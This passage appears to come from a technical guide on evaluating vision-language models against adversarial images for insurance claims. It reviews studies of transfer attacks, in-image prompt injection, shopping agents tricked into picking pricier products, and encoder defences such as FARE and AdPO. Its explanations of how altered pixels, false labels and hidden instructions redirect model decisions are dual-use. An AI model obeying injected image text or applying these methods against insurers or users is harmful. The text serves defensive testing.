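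The test conditions differed from an insurer's in several ways. The test images were 224 × 224, or about 50,000 pixels, while a modern phone takes pictures with millions. The insurer's software might reject such a small image, and a change computed for a small image may not work the same way on a large one. Jia and colleagues also measured image quality on only three examples, so their results don't establish whether a claims handler would notice changes of up to 16/255 across the whole set.

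Filtering the images made the attack succeed less often but did not stop it. Jia and colleagues tested this on six older commercial models with 100 pairs. The attack succeeded 85.5% of the time without a filter and 68.8% on average over six filters. The average was 73.1% for the four conventional filters, such as JPEG compression and reducing the number of colours, and 60.3% for the two neural networks trained to clean images.

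These rates are probably too high in absolute terms. On the full 1,000 pairs, the attack succeeded 75.0% of the time against the same six models without a filter. The 100 pairs may have been easier by chance. The researchers also chose some of the attack's settings by comparing results on 100 pairs, which would favour the attack if they were the same 100 pairs. The relative effect is a better guide. On average, the six filters prevented about a fifth of the successes.

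A slight blur worked much better as a filter in tests by Yuan and colleagues, reducing their attack's success rate to 3% on GPT-5.4, 22% on Gemini 3 Flash and 29% on Claude Opus 4.6. JPEG compression had little effect. A filter's effect therefore depends a lot on the attack, and neither group tried to design an attack that would survive a particular filter.

### What a similarity threshold counts

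Whether a success rate of 61.4% means the attacker controlled what the model said in most cases depends on how similar the two descriptions had to be. Yuan and colleagues published results for the same attack at four similarity thresholds. They also used 1,000 pairs, a budget of 16/255 and GPT-4o as the judge. The second column summarises how the judge's instructions describe scores at or just above each threshold.

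| Threshold | How the descriptions compare | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Same general theme | 75.4% | 94.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5 (usual) | Same subject, but from another perspective or with details missing | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| 0.7 | Same subject and core meaning | 26.8% | 58.5% | 32.5% |
| 0.9 | Same subject, closely related or nearly identical descriptions | 3.8% | 12.1% | 4.0% |

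Each row includes all the successes in the rows below it. On GPT-5.4, the attack reached the usual threshold for 44.5% of pairs but the 0.9 threshold for only 3.8%, so more than 90% of its successes were looser matches. For example, if the target shows a red kite over a beach, "a kite in a park" might pass at 0.5 but not at 0.9.

Jia and colleagues count a score of exactly 0.5 as a success, but Yuan and colleagues require a score above 0.5. If the judge often gives round scores, the same descriptions could produce a noticeably higher ASR under the first rule.

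The attack may succeed more often than the low rates at 0.9 suggest. Two people describing the same photograph in a sentence would often choose different details, and a model describing it twice might do the same. A tester could find out how strict the threshold is by having the model describe each target twice and scoring the two descriptions against each other. If only 30% of these pairs reached 0.9, an attack probably wouldn't do much better.

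Yuan and colleagues also took up to three nouns from each target's description and looked for them in the description of the altered image. GPT-5.4 mentioned at least one of the nouns in 73% of cases, most in 52% and all in 20%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 92%, 76% and 28%. The models therefore named all the target's main subjects much more often than their descriptions scored 0.9, which suggests that 0.9 is a very strict test of whether the attack changed what the model saw.

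Unrelated pictures rarely pass the usual threshold by accident. Yuan and colleagues ran four weak, older attacks on 100 pairs, and none succeeded more than 1% of the time on the commercial models. So nearly all of the 44.5% success rate on GPT-5.4 is probably due to the attack.

However, this method may count some failed attacks as successes. On Gemma 3, an open model from Google, the same weak attacks reached the usual threshold in 9% to 16% of cases and the stricter threshold of 0.9 in 4% to 10%. These rates are odd because the attacks almost never worked on other models, yet a score of 0.9 implies nearly identical descriptions. Gemma may have given the same uninformative reply to both pictures, which the judge would score as a match. A tester can check for this by reading a sample of the successes and scoring the unaltered source photographs in the same way.

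### From a wrong description to a wrong recommendation

The insurer needs to know how often a claimant could change the model's output from "cosmetic" to "structural", and the success rates for descriptions don't measure this at any threshold.

An attack can change a model's description of an image without changing its recommendation. A model that calls a hatchback a van may still assign the dent to the right repair category. If it describes the car as an umbrella, it may refuse to choose a category, and a claims handler would then look at the photograph. Jia and colleagues would count that description as a success if the attack's target image showed an umbrella, but it wouldn't benefit the claimant.

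A subtle alteration to a photograph could also change the recommendation without changing the description. For example, "a silver car with a damaged front bumper" fits both a scratched bumper and one with a buckled frame behind it, so the same description can still apply when a borderline photograph moves from one category to the other.

The similarity score would be almost useless for such photographs. If the insurer paired a picture of cosmetic damage with a target that shows structural damage to a similar car, the model might describe both as a damaged silver car even without an attack. The judge would then rate the descriptions as highly similar, and the tester would record a success for an unaltered image.

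The wording of the prompt also matters, because "Describe this image" lets the model mention whatever stands out, while a question about the bumper directs it to one part. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only descriptions and leave questions about images to future work. Their ASR therefore does not set an upper or lower limit on how often an attacker could change a particular recommendation. Their results do show that someone without access to a commercial model's parameters can change its description of an image, which is a good reason to test the recommendation directly.

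### Shopping agents and the cheaper product

Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, directly tested a purchasing decision by building 200 simulated shopping pages in the style of Amazon, eBay and Taobao. Each page offered an expensive product and a cheap one, and the user asked the model to buy the cheapest. The attacker, a merchant, altered the photograph of the expensive product within a perturbation budget of 8/255 and succeeded if the model selected that product.

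Unlike a comparison of descriptions, this design doesn't require a judge to decide whether two sentences are similar. The label check is also simple, because the printed prices stay the same and the right choice depends only on them, so the product photograph should make no difference.

| Change to the page | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| "Best Deal" label | 19% | 15% | 13% |
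| Pop-up | 22% | 20% | 18% |
| Altered photograph, one surrogate | 13% | 11% | 9% |
| Altered photograph, two surrogates | 41% | 39% | 35% |

Adding a second surrogate roughly tripled or quadrupled the success rate. With 200 pages, the 95% interval around 41% runs from about 34% to 48%, so chance can't explain the increase.

It is less clear that the attack made the models prefer the expensive product. A model that could no longer compare the prices and picked one of the two products at random would choose the expensive one half the time. The transfer rates are all below 50%, so random choice could account for them. But the white-box rate on an agent that uses the open model Qwen-VL was 82%, which is too high for random choice. A page with ten products would distinguish the two explanations better, because a model choosing at random would pick the merchant's product only about 10% of the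 time.

The effect also depended on the encoder. In what they call a preliminary check, Qian and Kang report a success rate of 82% with CLIP, the reference case, but 52% with EVA-CLIP, 45% with SigLIP and 39% with InternViT. Some of the drop may come from the loss of white-box access, because the rate was 30 points lower even with EVA-CLIP, a close relative of CLIP. An attack tuned to one of the other encoders might do better against that encoder.

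The researchers computed the alteration from the finished screenshot and the position where the model would have to click. Real merchants control their own photographs, but they generally can't predict which products will appear beside them or exactly where on the screen. The test of commercial models also ended after a single choice, so the agent had no later step in which it might open the product page and notice the price. All three commercial models date from 2024.

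The study shows that altering an irrelevant photograph can change a shopping agent's purchase, even when the commercial model's parameters are hidden. The rate it reports, 35% to 41%, is not a reliable estimate for shopping agents in late 2026. Models have changed since the study, which could lower the rate, but attacks have also improved, which could raise it.

### False labels and instructions in the picture

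Adding the "Best Deal" label required no surrogate model or computation, yet it worked more often than altering the photograph using one surrogate. Any model that can read text in a picture may be vulnerable to this kind of attack, even if its encoder is undisclosed.

A misleading label, such as a note on the bumper that reads "structural damage confirmed", falsely describes what the picture shows. An instruction tells the model what to do, such as which category to return. The note counts as an in-image injection only if the model treats it as an instruction.

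How a model should respond to a label depends on who wrote it. A tag from the insurer's own inspector is good evidence of structural damage, but the same words from a claimant are not. A model can't always tell who wrote a label, so the insurer needs to decide which text counts as evidence and put that rule in the model's prompt before it can score the answers. The model should always ignore instructions in a claimant's photograph, because they have no authority.

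The insurer can measure the two effects separately by making four versions of each photograph of cosmetic damage:

| Text in the photograph | What a change to "structural" suggests |
|---|---|
| None | This version gives the baseline rate of errors |
| Irrelevant words | The text hides something useful or distracts the model |
| A false label | The model accepts an unsupported claim as evidence |
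| An instruction | The model obeys text that has no authority |

The words should have the same size and position in each version. Suppose that out of 500 photographs, the model wrongly answers "structural" for 15 without text, 20 with irrelevant words, 95 with the false label and 60 with the instruction. Compared with irrelevant words, the label adds 75 errors, or 15 percentage points, and the instruction adds 40, or 8 points, so a tester who tried only the instruction would miss the larger problem.

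Qian and Kang did not include a version with irrelevant words, so some of the effect of the "Best Deal" label may come from its presence rather than its meaning. The label didn't include a price, so a model that compared the printed prices would still have chosen correctly.

Instructions hidden in images can do more serious harm in medicine. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) tested whether text hidden in medical images could make models give harmful answers about cancer. The study ran 594 attacks on Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core, and all four models were susceptible. Some of the text was so small or faint that a doctor looking at the same scan could miss it.

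A study of this kind presents the same images to several models, so its count of attacks is not a count of patients. The models date from 2024, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed on current ones. The more important finding for hospitals is that the attacker needs no access to the model. Someone who can alter a stored scan, or a file on its way to the model, can add an instruction that the doctor never sees.

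A study of missed tumours also has to subtract the tumours that the model misses without an attack. Suppose a model misses 30% of tumours on clean scans and 60% when the scans contain an instruction. The attack then raises the miss rate by 30 percentage points.

Developers sometimes publish how often prompt injections succeed against agents that browse the web or operate a computer. Before relying on such a figure, the insurer should check whether the injected instruction was in an image or in text, because a text filter may miss words that appear only in an image. It should also check whether the attacker had one attempt or many. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, a garage that tried 50 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

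An insurer with little time could reasonably test the model on photographs containing visible text before testing it on photographs with altered pixels. Its staff can make the photographs with text in an afternoon, and so could a claimant. Altering pixels takes more skill, and a change in software or compression may weaken the effect, but visible words usually remain readable. The insurer should record the model's exact version and the date of each test, since the provider may replace the model without renaming the service.

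## Testing the decision itself and confirming that failures are real

The insurer can test attacks on the repair category directly by altering photographs that the model already sorts correctly and counting how many it then gets wrong. Some of those errors will not be evidence of a successful attack, though, because the alteration may have hidden the damage, or the model may occasionally give a different answer to an unchanged photograph.

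In *DecisionRobust*, the October 2026 benchmark by Lan and colleagues, models return only decisions. The researchers checked whether each apparent failure was real.

### Models that return only decisions

The best known of these models is Jev, which the company TypeSafe AI announced in September 2026. They write no prose and return probabilities in one of three formats:

- Choice picks one of several options, such as the insurer's four repair categories.
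- Noul gives the probability that a statement is true. To choose among four categories, a tester asks about each one separately, rescales the four probabilities so that they add up to 1, and takes the highest.
- Score gives a rating on a scale. Lan and colleagues count it as correct if it is within 0.5 of the reference.

In each format, the tester only has to compare the answer with the reference.

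The image tests use 160 image-question pairs. In 100 of them, the model must apply a rule to an artificial scene, for example by counting the parcels that weigh no more than 0.7 kg. In another 30, it must pick the right button or link from those marked on a screenshot. The remaining 30 are 15 geometry problems and 15 calculations from financial tables.

The researchers altered these inputs in four ways:

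1. They applied five common corruptions (noise, blur, brightness changes, JPEG compression and reduced resolution) at five severities, which makes 25 versions of each image.
2. They computed one optimised image per question, with a budget of 8/255 and 200 steps, to make three surrogate models abandon their original answers.
3. They wrote an instruction on the image that named a wrong answer. Four wordings, four positions and three font sizes make 48 versions.
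4. They added the same four wordings to the question and left the image alone. A claimant couldn't normally do this, because it requires access to the insurer's prompt.

### Checking that the right answer is still there

If blur makes "0.5 kg" unreadable, a model's miscount of the parcels doesn't reveal a weakness that better training could fix. Lan and colleagues therefore gave each corrupted or optimised image to two outside models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 5, without the reference answer. A failure passed the label check only if both models gave that answer. For images with added text, GPT-5 replaced GPT-5 mini, and the checkers had to ignore the added text and answer from what was still visible.

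The table gives the ASR before and after this check. An attack succeeds on a question if any version of the image turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The first three models are the surrogates. The last column has no second figure because those tests use unaltered images.

| Model | Common corruptions | Optimised image | Text in the image | Text in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imajev-4B | 47.2% → 26.4% | 77.7% → 62.8% | 82.8% → 37.5% | 16.4% |
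| Visual-Jev-4B | 50.9% → 30.6% | 82.8% → 64.5% | 95.9% → 82.5% | 41.2% |
| Jev-Omni | 51.1% → 33.2% | 72.3% → 56.3% | 89.5% → 65.8% | 93.0% |
| OneJev-4B | 49.8% → 25.4% | 39.8% → 32.4% | 88.9% → 47.2% | 10.2% |
| StandardOne-8B | 70.4% → 47.0% | 7.0% → 6.2% | 91.4% → 49.2% | 35.2% |

Between a third and a half of the apparent failures under common corruptions did not pass the check. The check removed the most failures for blur, where Imajev-4B's failure rate fell from 40.0% to 14.8%. For brightness changes, the rate fell only from 10.0% to 6.8%. This difference is expected if the check works, because blur erases small print and a moderate change in brightness usually doesn't. On one set of screenshots, Imajev-4B's failure rate fell from 87.0% to 21.7%.

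Many failures did pass. In the parcel example, the labels read 0.5 kg and 4.9 kg, so one parcel qualifies. The labels were still readable under fairly mild blur, but Imajev-4B changed its answer from one to none. The probability it gave the right answer fell from 94.7% to 1.2%.

The optimised images had much less effect on models other than the surrogates. Besides the two in the table, the main comparison includes StandardOne-3B, with a checked rate of 8.9%, and NeoHorse-Jev-4B, with 11.7%. Across all ten models attacked by transfer, the checked rate ranged from 2.9% to 32.4% and was below 10% for seven. StandardOne-8B had the highest rate under common corruptions but one of the lowest under transfer attacks.

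Writing on the image was the most effective attack on a model the attacker had never seen. After the check, it still caused OneJev-4B and StandardOne-8B to answer nearly half the questions incorrectly. In most of these errors, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. The five models gave that answer in 29.7% to 79.4% of cases after the check.

### When the checkers are wrong

An automated checker may reject a real failure because it can't solve the question itself, or accept a spoiled image because it guessed the answer.

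Suppose the insurer uses two checkers who each sort a blurred but readable photograph correctly 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time, so the insurer discards 19% of the real failures. If blur has destroyed all the evidence and both checkers guess among four categories, both pick the right one in 1 of 16 cases. Requiring both to be right therefore excludes most unreadable photographs but makes the checked rate too low.

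Guessing is a bigger problem when the question gives away the answer. If the claim description mentions airbags, both checkers might return "structural" for a completely black photograph. The insurer should run the checkers on the original photographs and again with no photograph. It can't learn much about the alteration from a question that a checker gets wrong with the original or right with no photograph.

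The check is probably too strict for optimised images. A change of at most 8/255 is unlikely to hide a number in a table, but the check removed all of Visual-Jev-4B's failures on financial tables, where the unchecked rate was 50%. The question may have been too hard for one of the checkers. The attack may also have worked on a checker, since similar changes can alter how GPT and Claude models describe a picture. In that case, the check removes the attacks that transfer best. The unchecked rate may well be closer to the true failure rate for these images, though it is clearly too high for blur.

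Text in the image raises the same concern. If the checker obeys the injected instruction, it gives the wrong answer, and the researchers discard an attack that fooled the checker too. But the checker can also answer wrongly because the overlay covers a number it needs. Staff can tell these cases apart by looking at the image, so the insurer should have them review a random sample of both rejected and accepted failures.

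Evidence from text shows how unreliable such checks can be. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevAdvBench*, attacked Jev with twelve kinds of text edit and used language models to judge whether each edit had changed the correct answer. To test these judgments, they had Claude Opus 5.5 label 52 edits from successful attacks. The first review agreed with these labels 75% of the time, but its Cohen's kappa was only 0.14. Kappa corrects the observed agreement p for the agreement c expected by chance:

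κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

The review agreed with the labels 75% of the time, but chance agreement was about 71%, so it did only slightly better than chance (κ = 0.14). A stricter review agreed about as often but had a kappa of 0.41, because chance agreement was lower. The 52 labels came from another model, so neither kappa measures agreement with people. The researchers also used the same labels to tune the stricter review, which probably inflates its results.

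Checking is still much better than not checking. In one of the twelve attacks, the researchers added wrong options that closely resembled the right one. The attack appeared to succeed on 38.4% of questions before the review but only 8.3% after it, mostly because the new options had often restated the correct answer.

### Choosing a denominator

Lan and colleagues count attacks only on questions that the model answers correctly without them. Robust accuracy requires this denominator, which varies between models. Testers should report the number of questions as well as the percentage, because a weak model may answer few questions correctly even without an attack.

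The choice of what else to include can matter as much as the attack. Hu and colleagues published four rates for the same attacks on Jev:

| What counts | ASR |
|---|---|
| Every edit that turns a correct answer wrong | 55.1% |
| Only edits that pass the review, with the rest excluded from the total | 46.3% |
| The same, but rejected edits stay in the total as failed attacks | 32.3% |
| Questions on which at least one of the twelve attacks works | 91.5% |

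*DecisionRobust* follows the third approach and keeps the same denominator after the check, so its checked rates are the share of questions for which the researchers confirmed a failure. These rates would understate the vulnerability if an attacker could replace a rejected image with a valid one that makes the model fail.

The failure rates of 25.4% to 47.0% for common corruptions are per sample. An image counts as a failure if any of its 25 versions produces one, so adding more versions could raise these rates but not lower them.

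A driver with shaky hands uploads one blurred photograph, not 25 versions of it. To estimate how often ordinary faults cause errors, the insurer therefore needs the per-candidate rate, which counts each version separately, weighted by how common each fault is. A tester who has kept every answer can report both rates without further testing.

Unequal numbers of attempts also make some comparisons misleading. Text in the image had 48 attempts per question, while text in the question had four. The extra attempts could explain the entire difference for a model such as StandardOne-8B, which had rates of 49.2% with text in the image and 35.2% with text in the question. Jev-Omni was wrong more often with text in the question despite the fewer attempts, so its greater weakness there is probably real.

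### Running the unaltered images again

A model that sometimes changes its answer for no reason will appear to fail under any attack, even one that does nothing. To measure this, the tester sends the unaltered input again, as many times as there are altered versions. Hu and colleagues sent 2,388 of these repeat queries, using questions that Jev had answered correctly, and it answered 4 of them wrong (0.17%). They also counted an attack as successful only if at least two of three attempts gave a wrong answer, so a single stray error couldn't count.

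At an error rate of 0.17% per run, up to 4% of questions could fail at least once in 25 runs. The share would be lower if the same few borderline questions caused most of the errors.

Lan and colleagues reran text questions eight times each on Jev. In 15 of the 16 task groups, at most 4.2% of questions failed at least once. In the remaining group, on security incidents, 3 of 30 questions (10%) did. The attacks on that group had an unchecked rate of 26.7% but a checked rate of 10%, the same as with no attack. With 30 questions, the match could be a coincidence, but the checked rate is no evidence that the attacks had any effect on that group.

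This baseline covered only Jev, and only on text. A baseline may matter less for the open image models, since Hu and colleagues found error rates of at most 0.27% when they reran other open decision models on text. A commercial chat model that samples its answers could vary much more, so the insurer should measure the variation in its own system.

### What no failures in 15 cases means

None of the four transfer targets in the main comparison failed on an optimised geometry image. There were only 15 such images. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result can't reasonably rule out:

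upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model passes all 15 geometry questions, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 18%. A model that failed on 18% of such questions would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 15. The tester would need 59 cases without a failure to get the bound below 5%, and 299 to get it below 1%.

Even the 18% bound is too low here, because only questions that the model first answered correctly count. The published percentages imply that OneJev-4B answered at most eight of the geometry questions correctly on the original images, so its bound is at least 31%. The four models' results also can't be treated as 60 independent cases, because all four models saw the same 15 images. If the attack happened to be weak on those images, it would be weak for every model.

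Larger groups allow firmer comparisons. OneJev-4B's checked rate of 32.4% for optimised images corresponds to 35 of 108 questions, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 42%. StandardOne-8B's 6.2% is about 8 of 128, with an interval of 3% to 12%. The intervals are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

These intervals assume that the questions are independent. Related questions can make the interval much wider, as they did in Hu and colleagues' study. Changing the order of the evidence made Jev wrong on 18 of 25 questions, or 72%. Treating the questions as independent would give an interval of about 52% to 86%. But the questions came from no more than five scenarios, and when the researchers resampled whole scenarios, the interval ran from 33% to 100%. If the insurer tests 300 photographs of 40 cars, it should likewise resample whole cars rather than individual photographs.

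### From selected cases to a deployment

After the label check, Lan and colleagues built a smaller test set for comparing models. They favoured images that fooled more of the five models in the table, while keeping a range of tasks. They also checked the corrupted images by eye to confirm that people could read them. The final set has 200 corrupted or optimised images, 223 images with text written on them, and 120 questions with an added instruction. They then tested 12 more models that had not been used in the selection.

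Four of these show how differently a model can respond to the three kinds of attack. Each cell gives accuracy before and after.

| Model | Altered pixels | Text in the image | Text in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider v1.1-27B | 95.0% → 93.5% | 95.5% → 70.9% | 87.5% → 47.5% |
| OpenAI Decisions | 78.3% → 72.2% | 86.5% → 56.5% | 69.0% → 35.3% |
| GEV-26B | 78.0% → 80.0% | 90.1% → 68.2% | 87.5% → 52.5% |
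| Strands Decider-2B | 55.0% → 38.5% | 59.6% → 12.1% | 58.3% → 25.8% |

Perplexity's model had the lowest ASR of all 17 models for altered pixels, at 3.2%. But when the attacker added an instruction to the question, the model gave the attacker's answer in 45.7% of cases. These are about 6 of 190 cases and 48 of 105, so sampling error can't explain the gap. An insurer that tested only altered pixels would have considered this model almost immune to attack.

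GEV-26B got slightly more accurate when the pixels changed, because more answers went from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Its ASR was still above zero because ASR does not include the answers that improved.

These figures don't estimate how often a model would fail in use. The researchers chose images that had already fooled several models, so the set is harder than a random sample of altered images. The bias is worst for the five models used to select the images. For example, Visual-Jev-4B's accuracy on altered pixels fell from 72% to 22%, partly because the researchers had picked images that it got wrong. The 12 other models are a fairer comparison because they avoid that direct bias, but they still faced unusually effective attacks. To estimate its own failure rate, the insurer would draw a random sample of its photographs and keep every one, including those that no attack affects.

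The benchmark also tests only a single decision, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge, but the effect of a wrong decision depends on the steps that follow it. Hu and colleagues simulated a service that acts automatically when Jev's confidence is at least 0.8 and sends everything else to a person. They used questions that Jev had answered correctly and confidently before the attack. Under attack, only 58.7% of the decisions went through automatically, and 23.5% of those were wrong. So 13.8% of the attacked requests ended in a wrong automatic action, and the 41.3% below the threshold became extra work for staff. ASR alone does not measure the number of wrong payments or the extra workload.

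### Why captions and decisions give such different results

Jia and colleagues altered photographs to change how commercial models described them, and succeeded in 55.7% to 81.2% of cases. The optimised images in *DecisionRobust* seldom did as well on unfamiliar models. The two tests differ in almost every respect, so this comparison does not show that decisions are safer than descriptions.

| | Captions (Jia and colleagues) | Decisions (Lan and colleagues) |
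|---|---|---|
| Budget | 16/255 | 8/255 |
| Surrogates | Five image encoders | Three complete decision models |
| Aim | Make the image resemble a chosen target | Make the surrogates give up their answers |
| Success | A judge rates the two descriptions at least 0.5 for similarity | A correct decision becomes wrong and passes the label check |
| Denominator | All pairs of images | Questions first answered correctly |
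| Models attacked | Five commercial VLMs | Ten decision models |
| ASR | 55.7% to 81.2% | 2.9% to 32.4% |

The smaller budget probably explains part of the gap. Yuan and colleagues' caption attack succeeded less than half as often at 8/255 as at 16/255. Budget had a smaller effect in *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), which tested attacks on image-caption matching. The same increase in budget raised one attack's success rate from 63.3% to 72.2% and another's from 44.8% to 57.1%. Neither experiment involved decisions, and nobody knows what Lan and colleagues' attack would achieve at 16/255. Budget is unlikely to be the only cause, because Lan and colleagues' attack had success rates below 10% on seven of its ten targets, while Yuan and colleagues' attack averaged 28.3% at the same budget.

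The type of surrogate seems to matter more than the number. In Qian and Kang's shopping test, going from two surrogates to four raised the success rate on GPT-4o only from 41% to 45%. Lan and colleagues already used three, but their attack may have relied on details that only small, similar models share. Its checked rate was 32.4% on OneJev-4B but 3.6% on the 9-billion-parameter version and 2.9% on the 27-billion one. The commercial models in the caption tests are probably larger still, so size alone probably can't explain the difference. An obvious experiment is to attack the decision models using image encoders as surrogates.

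The caption attack should have been harder than the decision attack, because any wrong answer counts as a success in the decision test. But an attack that pushes an image towards the meaning of another may transfer better than one that pushes a surrogate away from its answer, because the second kind can exploit a quirk in how that surrogate gets from image to answer. In support of this, when Lan and colleagues took images computed for the Choice format and asked the same questions as separate true-or-false judgments, the unchecked ASR on Visual-Jev-4B fell from 82.8% to 10.8%. But it fell much less on the other two surrogates and hardly changed on OneJev-4B or StandardOne-8B, so the explanation fits Visual-Jev-4B better than the other models.

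The choice of scoring rule may also matter, because captions have no single correct answer. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) uses a model to judge captions and a different calculation for other tasks. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) counts a caption attack as successful when the similarity between image and text falls below a threshold, and averages the success rate over thresholds from 0.20 to 0.40. Its 67.5% success rate on GPT-4o isn't comparable with a rate based on a judge's score of 0.5, or with a count of wrong decisions.

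The best evidence on scoring comes from *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026), which used the same altered images for two tasks. On ordinary photographs, the most damaging attack lowered LLaVA-1.5's captioning score by 14.2 points and its score on general questions by 4.4. The two scores measure different things, but we would expect this pattern if a question directs the model to details that the attack left alone. But when the questions asked which objects were present in infrared images, models reported the attacker's object in 47.3% of answers, compared with 41.1% of captions. Asking about what the attack changed doesn't protect the model in this way, and a claimant would choose what to change with the insurer's question in mind.

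None of these explanations has been tested on decisions. The insurer could test some of them on its own model with a few hundred photographs of cosmetic damage. It would use the caption attack at 8/255 and 16/255 to push each photograph towards a picture of structural damage, then ask the model for both a description and a repair category. If the descriptions changed but the categories didn't, the decision would be the more robust output. If both changed, it would seem more likely that the low transfer rates in *DecisionRobust* resulted from a weak attack.

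## Choosing a defence and weighing its cost in accuracy

Suppose the insurer has confirmed that small changes to a photograph can change the model's answer from "cosmetic" to "structural". The insurer can retrain part of the model, correct the vectors that represent each photograph before the model answers, or leave the model unchanged and ask it more questions. Each option has a drawback, usually lower accuracy on unaltered photographs or more computing time. The published results are hard to compare, because even a weak defence can score well if nobody has attacked it properly.

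### Retraining the image encoder

Adversarial fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on attacked images. Developers often retrain only the image encoder and leave the connector and language model as they are. FARE, the method that Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, works as follows:

1. Take a photograph x and use PGD to find the change δ, within the budget, that moves its vector furthest from where the original encoder placed it.
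2. Adjust the encoder's parameters to bring the altered photograph's vector back towards that place.
3. Repeat with many photographs, computing fresh attacks as the encoder changes.

With φ for the new encoder and φ₀ for the original, training minimises the average over photographs of

max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²

Unlike FARE, an older method called TeCoA (2022) needs labelled images, because it pulls the attacked image towards the text of its correct label. FARE took about 0.2% of the computation OpenAI spent training CLIP.

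*AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) trains the encoder on whole answers. It connects the encoder to a small language model, and the combined model describes a photograph and an attacked version of it. Training adjusts the encoder so that the combined model prefers the description of the clean photograph and also gives that description when shown the attacked version. A larger VLM then uses the trained encoder. The table gives accuracy on VQA v2 for LLaVA-1.5-7B with four encoders.

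| Encoder | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 66.9% | 33.8% | 21.8% |
| FARE | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% |
| AdPO | 73.6% | 52.3% | 37.6% |

AdPO lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point here. Answering should take no longer than before, because only the encoder's parameters have changed. The extra computation is in training, which takes two passes through ImageNet (about 1.28 million images) with a ten-step attack on each image. The protection weakens when perturbations are larger than the 2/255 used in training. Accuracy was 22.5% at 8/255 and 14.9% at 16/255.

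AdPO's lead over FARE may be overstated. The figures for the original CLIP match those that Schlarmann and colleagues obtained with their ensemble of attacks, but Liu and colleagues describe only a 100-step Auto-PGD attack for their own tests. If they copied the older figures and tested AdPO with the weaker attack, the comparison favours AdPO.

The AdPO paper also reports 100 attempts to make the model output one of five chosen sentences, such as "An earthquake is about to happen", all of which failed. But it acknowledges that AdPO is particularly vulnerable when the attacker's target is close to what the picture shows. In one example, the attack made the model describe a white frisbee as a white plate. A claimant who wants the model to call damage "structural" instead of "cosmetic" has a similarly close target, so the 100 failed attempts give the insurer little assurance.

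### Why clean accuracy usually falls

In the linear example, the attacker succeeded by making tiny changes to thousands of pixel values, each with a small weight. A model can resist this by giving less weight to faint patterns, but a faint pattern, such as a hairline crack or a slightly uneven gap between two panels, may be the only sign of a bent frame. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning reduces an encoder's sensitivity to pixel changes by orders of magnitude, and argues that this also makes it less expressive. Schlarmann and colleagues found that an encoder trained against pixel changes of up to 2/255 kept more of its clean accuracy than one trained against changes of up to 4/255.

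Clean performance doesn't fall on every task. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), an encoder trained to resist attacks matched human judgments of which pictures look alike better than the ordinary version did, scoring 74.0 against 68.2. Ignoring faint detail may help on that task, since people ignore it too.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, investigated where in the encoder the loss arises by replacing parts of an ordinary CLIP encoder with the matching parts of FARE, starting from the input. On one set of object photographs, replacing the layer that turns image patches into vectors raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from 0% to 55.0%. Also replacing the first attention block, where patches first exchange information, raised it to 80.7%.

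FARE's first layer suppresses fine detail, and its first attention block gives nearly the same output for any picture. Replacing deeper layers added little robustness, and on flower photographs, which FARE was not trained on, replacing them lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Nie and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers had adapted too closely to ImageNet. If so, part of the usual loss in accuracy comes from discarding detail, and the part that comes from adapting too closely to ImageNet is avoidable.

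### Testing R-Adapt's claim

Their own defence, R-Adapt, tries to avoid the second part. It keeps every parameter of the original encoder and makes two additions. A mild blur removes the finest detail from each picture, and a fixed pattern A replaces most of the first attention block's output h:

new output = 0.8A + 0.2h

In the strongest version, R-Adapt+, the researchers learn A from 2,000 attacked images. The blur and the fixed pattern add very little computation to each answer.

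Averaged over 16 image classification datasets, clean accuracy was 67.0% for R-Adapt+, 69.8% for ordinary CLIP and 56.2% for FARE. Nie and colleagues also report that R-Adapt+ had higher robust accuracy than FARE at 4/255, 57.2% to 52.8%. They label the attack AutoAttack, but it is only one of AutoAttack's four parts, a version of Auto-PGD. Plain PGD, which should be the weaker attack, reduced R-Adapt+ to 53.5%, so Auto-PGD missed many harmful changes. On the lowest published figure for each method, R-Adapt+ and FARE are practically tied, at 53.5% and 52.8%. At 2/255, R-Adapt+ has a clearer lead, 57.9% to 53.3%.

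The results therefore support the claim about clean accuracy better than the claim about robustness, with some reservations. The average clean loss was 2.8 points, but accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% on photographs of food and from 54.8% to 45.6% on satellite images, perhaps because both depend on fine texture. Accuracy on scratched paint might fall for the same reason. The FARE encoder in the comparison was also trained at 4/255, and one trained at 2/255 would probably have lost less clean accuracy.

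Training for ten rounds may also have helped. With eight or fifteen rounds, robust accuracy was about 4 to 8 points lower on three of the four datasets the researchers checked. If they chose ten because it did best on those datasets, the published averages are somewhat too high.

Nie and colleagues also added R-Adapt+ to Qwen3-VL and attacked the model at 16/255 to change one object in each picture. The defence raised the share of questions on which the model still identified the original object from 37.9% to 73.8%, without reducing accuracy on clean images. But the undefended model answered every clean question correctly, so the questions were too easy to show how the defence affects accuracy on hard ones.

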